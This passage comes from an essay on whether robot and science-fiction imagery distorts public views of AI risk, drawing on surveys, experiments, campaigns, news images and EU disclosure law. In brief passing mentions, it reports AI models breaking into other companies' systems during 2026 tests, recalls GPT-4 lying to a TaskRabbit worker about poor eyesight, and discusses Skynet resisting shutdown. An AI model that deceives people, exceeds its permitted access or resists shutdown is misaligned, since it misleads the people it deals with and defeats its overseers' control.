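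These experts are also an unreliable benchmark. Each rated only 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated any one statement, and each expert average could easily be off by 25 points. The differences on cars and aircraft are too big to be chance, but the one on bias is borderline. Most of the experts were from Germany, and 11 of the 119 said they had only basic knowledge of AI. People who work on a technology may know its dangers best, or they may have grown too comfortable with them.

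### Do takeover stories crowd out present harms?

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning group. Within weeks, the journal *Nature* published an editorial calling for people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the risks AI poses today, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts in a reply. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case that year in *Scientific American*. They also argued that AI policy should rest on sound research, and that too much published research comes from company labs or from academics with industry funding.

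Critics argue that attention and money are limited, and that the risk of extinction gets more than its share of both because it is more dramatic than a biased hiring program. Technology companies benefit because regulators who are thinking about the machines of 2040 have less time for the products on sale now. Stories contribute to the problem by making the distant danger easy to describe. One expert quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that thought experiments about superintelligent AI make it very easy to talk about, which doesn't mean it poses the greatest risk.

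Robot images could also plausibly increase concern about other AI risks rather than displace it. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger from AI usually adds to concern about the others. For example, someone who starts reading about AI because of a frightening headline may well end up reading about deepfakes.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*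 so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how big their impact would be.

Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But people didn't become less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment they also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing those. Whatever they had read, people considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2023 American survey in which people similarly worried more about lost jobs than about extinction. All of these answers predate 2026, when AI models broke into other companies'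 systems during tests, so people's priorities may have changed since.

One result fits the critics' case. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments. With that many tests, about three would look significant by chance even if none of the predictions were true. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be due to chance.

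The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people forget about bias, but they don't test the effect of robot images. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger the headlines described, and didn't compare a warning that featured a robot with the same warning without one. Rating scales are also a weak test of crowding out, because people can say they are very worried about every risk, whereas a regulator has to divide a limited number of inspectors among them. Participants rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as the impact of present harms, which suggests that a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate a catastrophe as worse.

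In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that long-term risks are "not automatically" discussed at the expense of present ones. Institutions could still behave differently from newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible. The review leaves that question open, because a survey of individuals can't show how governments and funders divide their time and money.

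An experiment mainly about language, *Does anthropomorphic language impact public perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), offers another hint. After 97 Americans read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, they took a darker view of AI's effect on society, but their expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed. If reading about such risks once pushed ordinary concerns out of people's minds, those expectations might have shifted. The evidence is indirect because the experiment measured whether participants thought AI would match or replace people at work, not how much this worried them.

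### Does the robot make the danger look silly?

People might also take extinction warnings less seriously because they resemble films. Vicsek and Pinter raised this possibility after their interviews in Budapest, and examples of people using the comparison dismissively are easy to find. One of Karanam's researchers said they were not worried about a rogue AI like HAL or Skynet, but about people misusing much stupider systems. Another complained that the public sees AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Even Hoes, when she announced her results online, contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom", a phrase that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* described as obnoxious.

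How many people reject the warning for this reason is a separate question. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 31.2% who disagreed. Multiplying each reason's share of that group by 0.312 gives its share of everyone surveyed.

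| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone surveyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11.2% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7.3% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 6.7% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 0.9% |
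| AI has no body | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The last row represents two people. One asked how AI could possibly wipe people out "without a physical body", and the other thought AI could take over only if somebody gave it a physical presence. Almost nobody volunteered this objection. Far more people thought that climate change, pandemics or nuclear war deserved more attention, and the statement's wording probably encouraged that reply by naming two of the three.

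The true number of people who had these thoughts is probably higher, so 0.9% and 0.2% are best read as minimums. Survey respondents tend to give only one reason in a written comment. Someone who thought both that other problems matter more and that the warning sounded like *The Terminator* may have written down only the first because it seemed more respectable. Others may not know why an idea strikes them as absurd. Rethink Priorities also coded only the comments of people who disagreed, and some of those who agreed or weren't sure may have found the warning a bit silly too.

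These figures are minimums for how many people had the thought, but not for how many it persuaded. Someone who already considers AI harmless might use "too many sci-fi movies" as a convenient way of saying so. Such a person would have disagreed even without the films.

The 5% who thought AI wasn't capable of causing harm may be a better sign of fiction's influence than the 2.9% who mentioned fiction. Several said that AI has no emotions or consciousness and therefore no reason to take over, which is a reply to stories about resentful androids. But people could also have got the idea that motives require feelings from dealing with other people.

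A British survey hints that embarrassment keeps some people quiet about AI. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. In results weighted to match the population, 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI or robots. A year earlier, 17% had picked "AI/robots" from a list offered by the polling company YouGov.

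The figure for climate change rose from 38% when YouGov's respondents chose from a list to 58% when people had to come up with their own answers. This is partly because nearly everyone in the newer survey named three things, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two. Naming more things should have raised the figure for AI too, but it nearly halved. Rethink Priorities suggests that either AI doesn't occur to people until they see it on a list, or it does and they leave it out for fear of looking silly.

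Survey researchers have a standard way to tell these apart. They give half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I worry that AI could wipe out humanity". They ask people only how many of the statements apply to them. Nobody has to reveal which statements they picked, but the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who picked the sensitive one. If the averages were 2.10 and 2.35, the share would be 25%. If only 15% admitted to the worry when asked directly, embarrassment would be a good explanation for the 10-point gap.

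### Does a body draw worry towards physical injury?

Some evidence that robot bodies attract worry comes from *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), a study by Ipsos MORI for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. It combined a survey of 978 people with weekend workshops in Birmingham and London and evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. Workshop participants discussed uses of machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and placed them on a chart by their risk and value to society.

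The people Ipsos MORI consulted rated self-driving cars as the riskiest application and also considered machines in the home risky. They thought tailored marketing and personalised teaching were much safer. Ipsos MORI concluded that applications with a physical body tended to look riskier because people feared physical harm. The exception was that people rated medical diagnosis as low-risk, even though a software mistake can kill, because they had heard that it worked and expected a doctor to check the results.

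Press coverage made the finding sound firmer than it was. In *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, Rodriguez wrote that a survey had found people in Britain more scared of AI in cars and household devices than in policing. The comparison came from the workshops, which can't represent the country. Rodriguez did include a useful warning from Julia Powles, a researcher at Cornell. The organisers had illustrated medical AI with a striking success in breast cancer diagnosis, and Powles pointed out that nobody had shown such systems to be reliable in general. A different example might have moved diagnosis up the chart.

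A bigger problem is that the uses differed in much more than having a body. A car can run someone over, unlike a shopping advert, so people who rated the car as riskier may just have been right. Cars also make decisions in a fraction of a second, with no doctor to check them. Robots in the home raised worries unrelated to injury. Participants feared that older people would lose human company, and one thought a care robot would be "good for lifting people but not for anything emotional".

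Whether this was a distortion again depends on the benchmark. Rodriguez mentions the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who considers algorithms dangerous when they work in secret, operate on a large scale, and do damage. A biased policing program could meet all three conditions without physically touching anyone. Comparing it with a car crash means weighing a smaller harm to many people, most of whom never find out about it, against a terrible harm to a few. There is no neutral way to make that comparison, but people might undercount the harm they can't see.

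Brauner and colleagues' newer figures seem to support this. The public rated self-driving cars and aircraft about 50 points riskier than experts did, while experts were more worried about AI favouring certain groups. But the public also gave much higher risk ratings than experts to several items that don't involve a body, including some that sound pleasant. The difference was 64 points for AI helping people have better relationships, 62 for AI explaining its decisions and 50 for AI creating many jobs. Perhaps people who expect little good from AI rate everything as high risk, which would explain the gap for self-driving cars even if having a body had no special effect. For AI as a conversation partner in elderly care, which many people might picture as a robot, the difference was 17 points, about average.

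Experiments are a better guide, because researchers can change the robot's body and keep the task the same. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people judge under uncertainty whether they were looking at enemy fighters or civilians, with advice from a humanlike robot. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference to how much people trusted its advice. In a second experiment, with on-screen robots only, people trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one. If anything, a human shape made people a little less cautious, even in a scenario with lives at stake.

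Machines don't appear to need a body to make people worry about lost jobs, either. In her dissertation, Grundke found that people felt their status was under threat when they worked with a machine that did job-related tasks better than humans. This happened both in a laboratory experiment with 104 people and the small robot NAO and in an online version with 589 people and a simulated AI that had no body. The online result shows that software alone can produce this feeling, but the two studies were separate and involved different people, so they can't show which kind of machine is more threatening.

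This doesn't rule out that a robot's body affects how much people worry. Holbrook and colleagues measured trust in advice, and someone can trust a robot's judgement and still fear that it will physically hurt them. But the claim that bodies distract people from software harms rests mostly on a handful of workshops from nearly ten years ago, in which the machines with bodies really were more likely to hurt someone.

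### Describing software in human terms

Robots with faces make AI seem human, and so do journalists when they write that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides". Critics worry that such language leads people to overestimate AI, which could make them too afraid of losing control of it and too trusting of bad products. Hou and colleagues tested this in the first half of 2026 with 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about AI.

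The researchers prepared two versions of each article. According to one version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while according to the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Half of the readers got articles about language models and half about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

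Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which can support the conclusion that something has no effect as well as the conclusion that it has one:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if the effect is real than if it is not, and a factor of 0.1 means they are ten times as likely if there is no effect. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the data favoured no effect of human wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control. The result for the other outcome, how good AI will be at teaching, was inconclusive.

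Fixed opinions don't explain this, because the 97 people who read the catastrophic articles came away with a darker view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000). Their confidence in safety testing also appeared to fall (Bayes factor about 37), but that result is less secure. The researchers asked the same question about society before and after, but they asked different questions about testing. The later testing questions may simply have drawn gloomier answers, and the researchers had no comparison group for these readers.

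Even the catastrophic articles had no clear effect on whether people thought humans would lose control of AI. A picture of an android would probably not have much more effect than several pages of explicit warnings, although pictures may work differently from arguments. The paper also reports strong evidence that these readers went on to describe AI in more human terms themselves, but its Bayes factor of 2.67 is weak evidence.

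Hou and colleagues studied a single reading session, and they acknowledge that years of such language could have an effect that an hour doesn't. People responded to claims that AI is dangerous, but hardly at all to wording that said the software "thinks". This suggests that content matters more than style for the distortion argument.

### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether giving an AI a humanlike body changes how people rank AI risks, by describing the same risk to everyone and including the body for only some of them. In September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still described it as possible that humanlike framing makes speculative dangers more vivid, and called for research into whether it does.

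Several researchers have come close to testing whether robot images change which AI risks people prioritize. In one experiment, people watched a video of either a realistic android or a more mechanical humanoid. When the researchers claimed that the robot could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks, the android made robots seem more threatening than the humanoid did. Without that claim, the type of robot made no significant difference. This suggests that a human appearance matters mainly when people believe the machine is very capable. But the experiment didn't include AI without a body, and it measured how threatening people found robots, not which AI risks they thought mattered most.

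In 2026, Vonasch, a psychologist in New Zealand, and his co-authors published an experiment that offers a better template for testing whether robot images distort the public's priorities. People read about someone offering them a free parking space, sometimes with an unexplained $10 as well, and said what they thought the catch was. The offer came from a human or one of five robots that varied in how human they looked, while the story stayed the same. A test of distortion could use the same design, but the story would have to be about AI risk instead of parking.

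A good test would use a danger that a body can't make worse. For example, all participants could read about an AI system that approves loans and payments at a bank, with the same list of what it can and can't do. One group would see it as text on a screen, another as a plainly mechanical robot at a desk, and a third as an android at the same desk. Neither the robot nor the android could leave the desk or touch anybody. Participants would then divide 100 points among the same eight AI risks, including fraud, bias, lost jobs, physical accidents and loss of control. Because the total is fixed, they would have to choose between risks, which participants didn't have to do when giving ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

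If the android reminds people of takeover stories, and those stories distract them from present harms, the android group should give more points to loss of control and fewer to bias and fraud. If the android makes the danger look silly, people should give loss of control fewer points and say they would be more embarrassed to bring it up with a friend. If seeing a robot's body makes people think of injury, both robot groups should give more points to physical accidents, even though the machine at the bank can't cause one.

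This design also avoids part of the problem with benchmarks. Because the system is equally dangerous in all three versions, a difference between the groups would show that its appearance alone had changed people's priorities, without anyone first having to settle how likely extinction is. It still wouldn't show which group's ranking was better, since people who see only a screen may not be worried enough.

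The experiment would have to be large, because effects of this kind tend to be small. In the biggest of Pauketat and colleagues' experiments, describing an AI as autonomous made AI seem more harmful by only 0.11 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need this many people in each:

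n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

Three groups would require about 4,700 people, fewer than half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The researchers should also compare the spread of the answers, not just the averages. If the android made half of its viewers add ten points to loss of control and the other half take ten away, the average wouldn't change.

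## How campaigners, journalists and lawmakers use these images

Campaigners, journalists and lawmakers have had to decide how to use robot images without results from such an experiment. Many campaigners have tried to avoid images of the Terminator, but news editors have kept printing them. Two films about dangerous machines reached American presidents, but neither machine had a human body. The newest laws about machines that pass as people mostly cover chatbots, though some also cover robots.

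### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Human Rights Watch led its launch in April 2013, and critics soon accused it of exploiting Hollywood. The political scientist Charli Carpenter investigated the accusation by interviewing leading campaigners and attending their events. She published the results in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), after a shorter account in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

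According to Carpenter, fiction at first held back the campaign against autonomous weapons. Scientists began warning about these weapons around 2007, and some of them later formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. When the committee asked disarmament NGOs for help, they refused because the press was already illustrating the subject with *The Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica*, and they feared that people would dismiss it as science fiction. This is some of the best evidence that robot images can make a danger look silly, because it concerns what organisations did rather than what people told a survey. However, it relies on the NGOs' own explanation, and they may also have had other reasons, such as a lack of money.

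When the NGOs took up the cause, they adopted the name "killer robots" partly as a defence. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of disarmament work, compared this to Tyrion Lannister's advice in *Game of Thrones* to wear an insult as armour. He wanted to mention science fiction once and then move on to real weapons. The campaigners' mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, but in reports and in meetings with governments they said "fully autonomous weapons" and argued about whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian.

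Delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014. Carpenter reports that the only speakers who invoked *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* on the floor were supporters of the weapons, who wanted to portray the campaigners' case against them as hype. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the meeting under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN", with a still from *RoboCop*.

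Campaigners seem to have kept films out of their diplomatic arguments more strictly than out of their writing for the public. Carpenter, whose account is sympathetic to them, says they generally avoided science fiction apart from the campaign's name, and that news editors usually chose the headlines that mentioned films. This is slightly too simple, since the reference list of her 2016 article includes two 2014 pieces by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham: "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", on the campaign's own website, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", which appeared on Human Rights Watch's website about a week before the Geneva meeting.

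The name probably helped the campaigners get noticed. Carpenter thought it affected how the media covered the campaign, although in her surveys it made no difference to what the public thought of the weapons.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons later made their own fiction. In 2017, the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva. The film's makers chose to depict killer drones rather than humanoid robots. The drones are small enough to sit in a person's palm and find their victims by face recognition.

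### Should people who warn about AI disown the Terminator?

People who warn about losing control of AI have mostly tried to distance themselves from *The Terminator*. In a 2018 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, Eliezer Yudkowsky said everyone on all sides was annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article. Harris called the idea that AI would spontaneously turn malicious "a cartoon fear". The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk. She argued that if people imagine robots that come to hate humanity and arrive with guns, they will naturally find the whole idea ridiculous.

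All three quotations appear in an Effective Altruism Forum post by skluug, who thinks it is a mistake to disown the film. In skluug's view, the story and the real concern both assume that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skluug therefore thinks that someone who asks whether AI could really turn on humanity, as in *The Terminator*, has understood the worry quite well, and that telling them they haven't makes them feel stupid.

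skluug also points out that critics misremember the plot. Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film it decides that all people are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to pull the plug. This is close to the instrumental convergence argument about shutdown. skluug grants that the time travel is silly and that Skynet never does anything very clever, since there would be no film if the humans had no chance. But on that view the real danger is worse than the film, which is hardly a reason to tell people it is different.

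skluug suspects that many people reject the comparison between AI risk and *The Terminator* because it sounds crazy, whether or not it is accurate. An audience that is told "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then hears a description of machines exterminating humanity will be confused or suspect a trick. Fiction might even help. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out around the time that efforts to track asteroids won political support in the United States. But people had also recently seen a real comet hit Jupiter, so it's hard to know how much the films contributed. Ord wasn't optimistic that other causes could repeat the success.

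The two sides are partly talking about different parts of the film. Piper's description of robots with guns fits what most people remember, and skluug is right about Skynet. A campaigner could keep the comparison and say which part is relevant. skluug goes too far in claiming that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because it might really happen. As Yudkowsky argued in 2007, people would write a good story whether or not the danger was real.

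Nobody seems to have tested whether disowning the film or embracing it persuades more people. Disowning it may not help much, since very few of the people who rejected the extinction statement in Rethink Priorities' survey called the fear science fiction. Embracing it could still put off people who had been taking the subject seriously, and the survey didn't measure how many would react that way.

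Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that the comparison keeps coming back because people judge a new problem by whatever examples come easily to mind, and human history has few examples of technology threatening everyone. Experts do this too. An investor's long warning about advanced AI in the *Financial Times* referred to *Jurassic Park*. If Drezner is right, people should rely on the film somewhat less as real incidents accumulate, such as the break-ins by AI models during tests in 2026.

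Even people who want to discuss dangers other than killer robots often turn to fiction. CSET's *Science Fiction Won't Kill You, but the Terms of Service Will* (2025) summarises an article by Ali Crawford, who thinks the real danger comes from corporate systems that quietly change how people behave. Crawford uses *Black Mirror*, *Her* and the video game *Cyberpunk 2077* to make the argument.

### Talking about jobs and children instead

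Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that campaigners should instead lead with harms closer to home, such as those to jobs and children. They take the extinction risk seriously, and want public pressure over these harms to lead to rules that would also reduce that risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction is a hard subject to campaign on. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to something outside their experience. The first reason relies on terror management theory, and a large replication project failed to reproduce one of that theory's best-known effects. They also suggest, but didn't test, that films such as *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* help people understand catastrophic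 risk but leave them feeling that it belongs with superhero villains.

They did test 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. With 60 places to fill, each person saw a given message between three and four times on average. In the simplest way of scoring such a test, a message's score is:

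score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

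The method is good at ranking messages because it makes people choose between them, but this also means it can't show whether any message works. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores must balance out around zero, and some theme would come last even if all six led people to contact their representatives. The test also didn't record whether people acted on the messages they found compelling. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but seldom connected the subject with political action because they saw retraining as their own responsibility, so campaigners may struggle to mobilise people with it.

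skluug's point about honesty applies here too. If a campaigner's main fear is extinction, talking only about jobs hides the reason for the campaign, and it may produce laws about jobs that do nothing about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues would probably reply that some rules help with both. That depends on the rule. Independent testing of powerful models might, but a law that makes chatbots tell children to take a break almost certainly wouldn't.

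The messages were all text, so the test gives no direct evidence about robot images. It does suggest that a picture of a killer android would do little to help campaigners win over people who aren't already worried.

### Pictures of AI in the news

Articles about AI often use stock pictures of a white plastic humanoid staring into the distance or touching a human fingertip, as in Michelangelo's painting of God and Adam. The background is usually blue. Other common images include glowing brains, streams of computer code and the Terminator.

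Researchers have mostly studied what such pictures contain. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argued that humanlike pictures of AI are overwhelmingly white, in features as well as in colour. They thought this made it easier to imagine AI as a powerful professional or a conqueror, and harder to notice AI's effects on people who aren't white. The philosopher Alberto Romele argued in 2022 that people who work on AI ethics had neglected stock images. His main complaint was that the pictures discourage debate, and he didn't think making them more accurate would solve this alone. These are interpretations of the pictures, and they don't measure what readers take away from them.

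Official publications use these images too. The European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), a web page from May about telling people when they are dealing with AI, included a drawing of a humanoid robot with a tablet in one hand and holographic documents at the other, captioned as a representation of transparency. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the page for the final version, shows a person using an AI interface instead, though two web pages are not evidence of a change in policy.

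Better Images of AI, a project run by the British non-profit We and AI with several partners, has offered free alternative images of AI since 2021. It advises against humanoid robots, glowing brains and references to science fiction, and recommends pictures that show what a system does, the people who build it or are affected by it, or the materials and energy it uses. This is sensible if the aim is accuracy. An article about a program that screens job applications, for example, doesn't need a picture of a robot.

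No published experiment seems to have shown that replacing a robot with one of these alternatives changes how readers rank the risks of AI. The closest evidence is the older experiment by Brewer and colleagues, in which pictures of fictional machines seemed to have the most effect when they matched the argument beside them. That would suggest that a picture of the Terminator might reinforce a story about losing control of AI but has little effect above one about biased hiring. A news website could cheaply test the alternatives by showing half its readers each picture above the same article and then asking them a few questions.

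### Two presidents at the cinema

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenage hacker, at Camp David in early June 1983. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in his 2016 book *Dark Territory*. A few days later, at a White House meeting about nuclear arms, Reagan described the plot to the officials and members of Congress present. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers.

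The account is believable, because Reagan asked his question right after the film and a named general went away to answer it. The film's link to the directive is weaker, because the directive came fifteen months later and other events may have contributed. In the summer of 1983, the press reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Specialists had also been warning about the problem since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. The film probably led the president to ask a question that his own experts had failed to raise with him, but crediting it with the policy would be a stretch.

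A House committee report on the 1984 computer crime law referred to *WarGames* as a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial into other machines. Lawmakers rarely cite films for facts, but *WarGames* was fairly accurate on this point.

Washington responded to the teenage hacker in *WarGames* rather than to the machine that can't tell a game from a war. The policies that followed dealt with computer break-ins and had little to do with AI. If Vessey was right that the real problem was worse than the film showed, the film also brought Reagan's view closer to his experts' view instead of distorting it.

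The evidence about Joe Biden is thinner. On 30 October 2023, he signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

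Reed's account shows only that he thought the film had added to a worry Biden already had, and he gave it to a reporter while the White House was publicising the order. The administration had published its principles for AI in autumn 2022 and had met the heads of the leading companies in May 2023, two months before the film came out. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and heard how convincingly AI could clone a voice, and these seem at least as likely as the film to have alarmed him. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so any effect the film had on it didn't last.

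Neither *WarGames* nor *Mission: Impossible* has an android. The computer in the first is a large cabinet with flashing lights, and the villain in the second is software called the Entity. The Entity sinks a submarine by falsifying the crew's instrument readings, and it relies on human helpers for physical work. It passes as a person once, when it imitates a hero's voice over his team's radio. Fiction can evidently get a president's attention, but these two examples don't support the claim that robots in human disguise distort policy.

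### Counterfeit people

In "The Problem With Counterfeit People", published in *The Atlantic* in May 2023, the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned about machines that pass as people online, rather than about androids. He argued that AI had made it possible for anyone to create these fake people, and he called them the most dangerous artefacts in human history.

Dennett based his case on a comparison with counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats whoever accepts it, but if there are enough forgeries, people stop trusting real notes as well. Similarly, a fake person may cheat one victim, but large numbers of them would make it unsafe to trust any stranger online. Democracy depends on citizens who can inform themselves and reach agreement, and Dennett feared that whoever controlled the most persuasive fakes could manipulate those citizens by playing on their fears and competing for their attention.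 People are easy targets because they naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as if it had beliefs and wishes.

Dennett also took his remedy from banknotes. Many notes carry a pattern of small circles that photocopiers and scanners detect and are designed not to copy. He wanted AI companies to put a similar watermark in everything their systems produce, and phone and computer makers to build in software that detects it. He also wanted severe penalties for anyone who made counterfeit people or passed them on.

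The comparison works well for the loss of trust but less well for the remedy. Governments control the paper, ink and presses used for real money, but nobody has that kind of control over text. A person can retype a paragraph and lose any hidden mark, and anyone can download an AI model and run it without a watermark. Dennett admitted that his scheme wouldn't be foolproof, but he thought making counterfeiting costly and risky would be enough.

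Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, had proposed a simpler rule seven years earlier in an article called "Turing's Red Flag". Under his rule, designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. The title refers to a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle with a red flag.

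The influence of fiction is easy to see in this case, because Walsh used *Blade Runner*, *Ex Machina* and *Metropolis* to introduce the problem. But he applied the rule to real technology that raises the problem in another form, including self-driving cars, which other drivers might want to recognise, and programs that play online poker.

The first part of Walsh's rule would ban an android that perfectly copied a human being, because people would mistake it for a person until it spoke. The second part would allow the android as long as it introduced itself as a machine, and this is the part lawmakers have mostly adopted.

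### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest of these rules. Under Article 50, a company that provides an AI system meant to interact directly with people must design it to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. The system must tell them by the time the interaction begins. The article also requires generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on their output and professional users of AI to label deepfakes.

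These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cobalt notes that an amending law in July postponed other parts of the Act but not these. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies with older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

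The guidelines on Article 50 that the European Commission (2026) issued in July name humanoid robots and robotic pets, alongside chatbots and voice assistants, among the systems that must identify themselves. Industrial robots that work in a closed area and don't deal with people are exempt. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explained that the guidelines would not apply until the Commission had formally adopted them in all the EU's languages. By early November, the Commission's website described them as adopted. The guidelines explain the law but don't replace it, and courts could read Article 50 differently.

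Whether a robot needs a notice depends on how obvious it is that it's a machine. Under the guidelines, visible mechanical parts make this more obvious, and a close resemblance to the real thing makes it less so. A company can skip the notice only if an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt", and the bar is higher where children or people with disabilities may be present. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, advice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that a dancing robot with visible mechanics needs no notice but a lifelike robot pet does. So a robot with a bare metal skeleton could walk around a shopping centre without a notice, but it would need one if it were covered in convincing skin.

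With its original fabric covering, XPeng's IRON robot would need to tell anyone it dealt with in Europe that it was a machine. The plainer redesign is easier to recognise as one, but children visiting a car showroom may not realise what it is, so a careful company would probably add a notice anyway.

The notice has to be clear, so a line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is calling the system an "assistant". A system must also say that it is AI whenever someone asks, and an AI agent that deals with strangers must say whom it is acting for. GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker about its poor eyesight would break these rules if a commercial product used it today.

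The law leaves some gaps for androids:

- It covers interaction, meaning a two-way exchange. The android that sat idling at a café table in Linz, without responding to anyone, probably wouldn't have needed a notice, although it fooled some visitors.
- It covers AI. If a hidden operator supplies an android's words, people are wrong about the body in front of them but right that they are talking to a person, and it isn't clear that the duty would apply.
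- The duty falls on the provider. If the owner of a plainly mechanical robot later fits it with a wig and a silicone face, the maker may have done nothing wrong.

Police don't have to disclose an AI system if a law authorises them to use it undercover, so a machine could pass as human to catch criminals. Researchers also don't have to disclose a system they use only for science. The guidelines give the example of a study of whether people can tell a speaking AI system from a human, so somebody could lawfully repeat the café experiment with a modern android.

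### California and China

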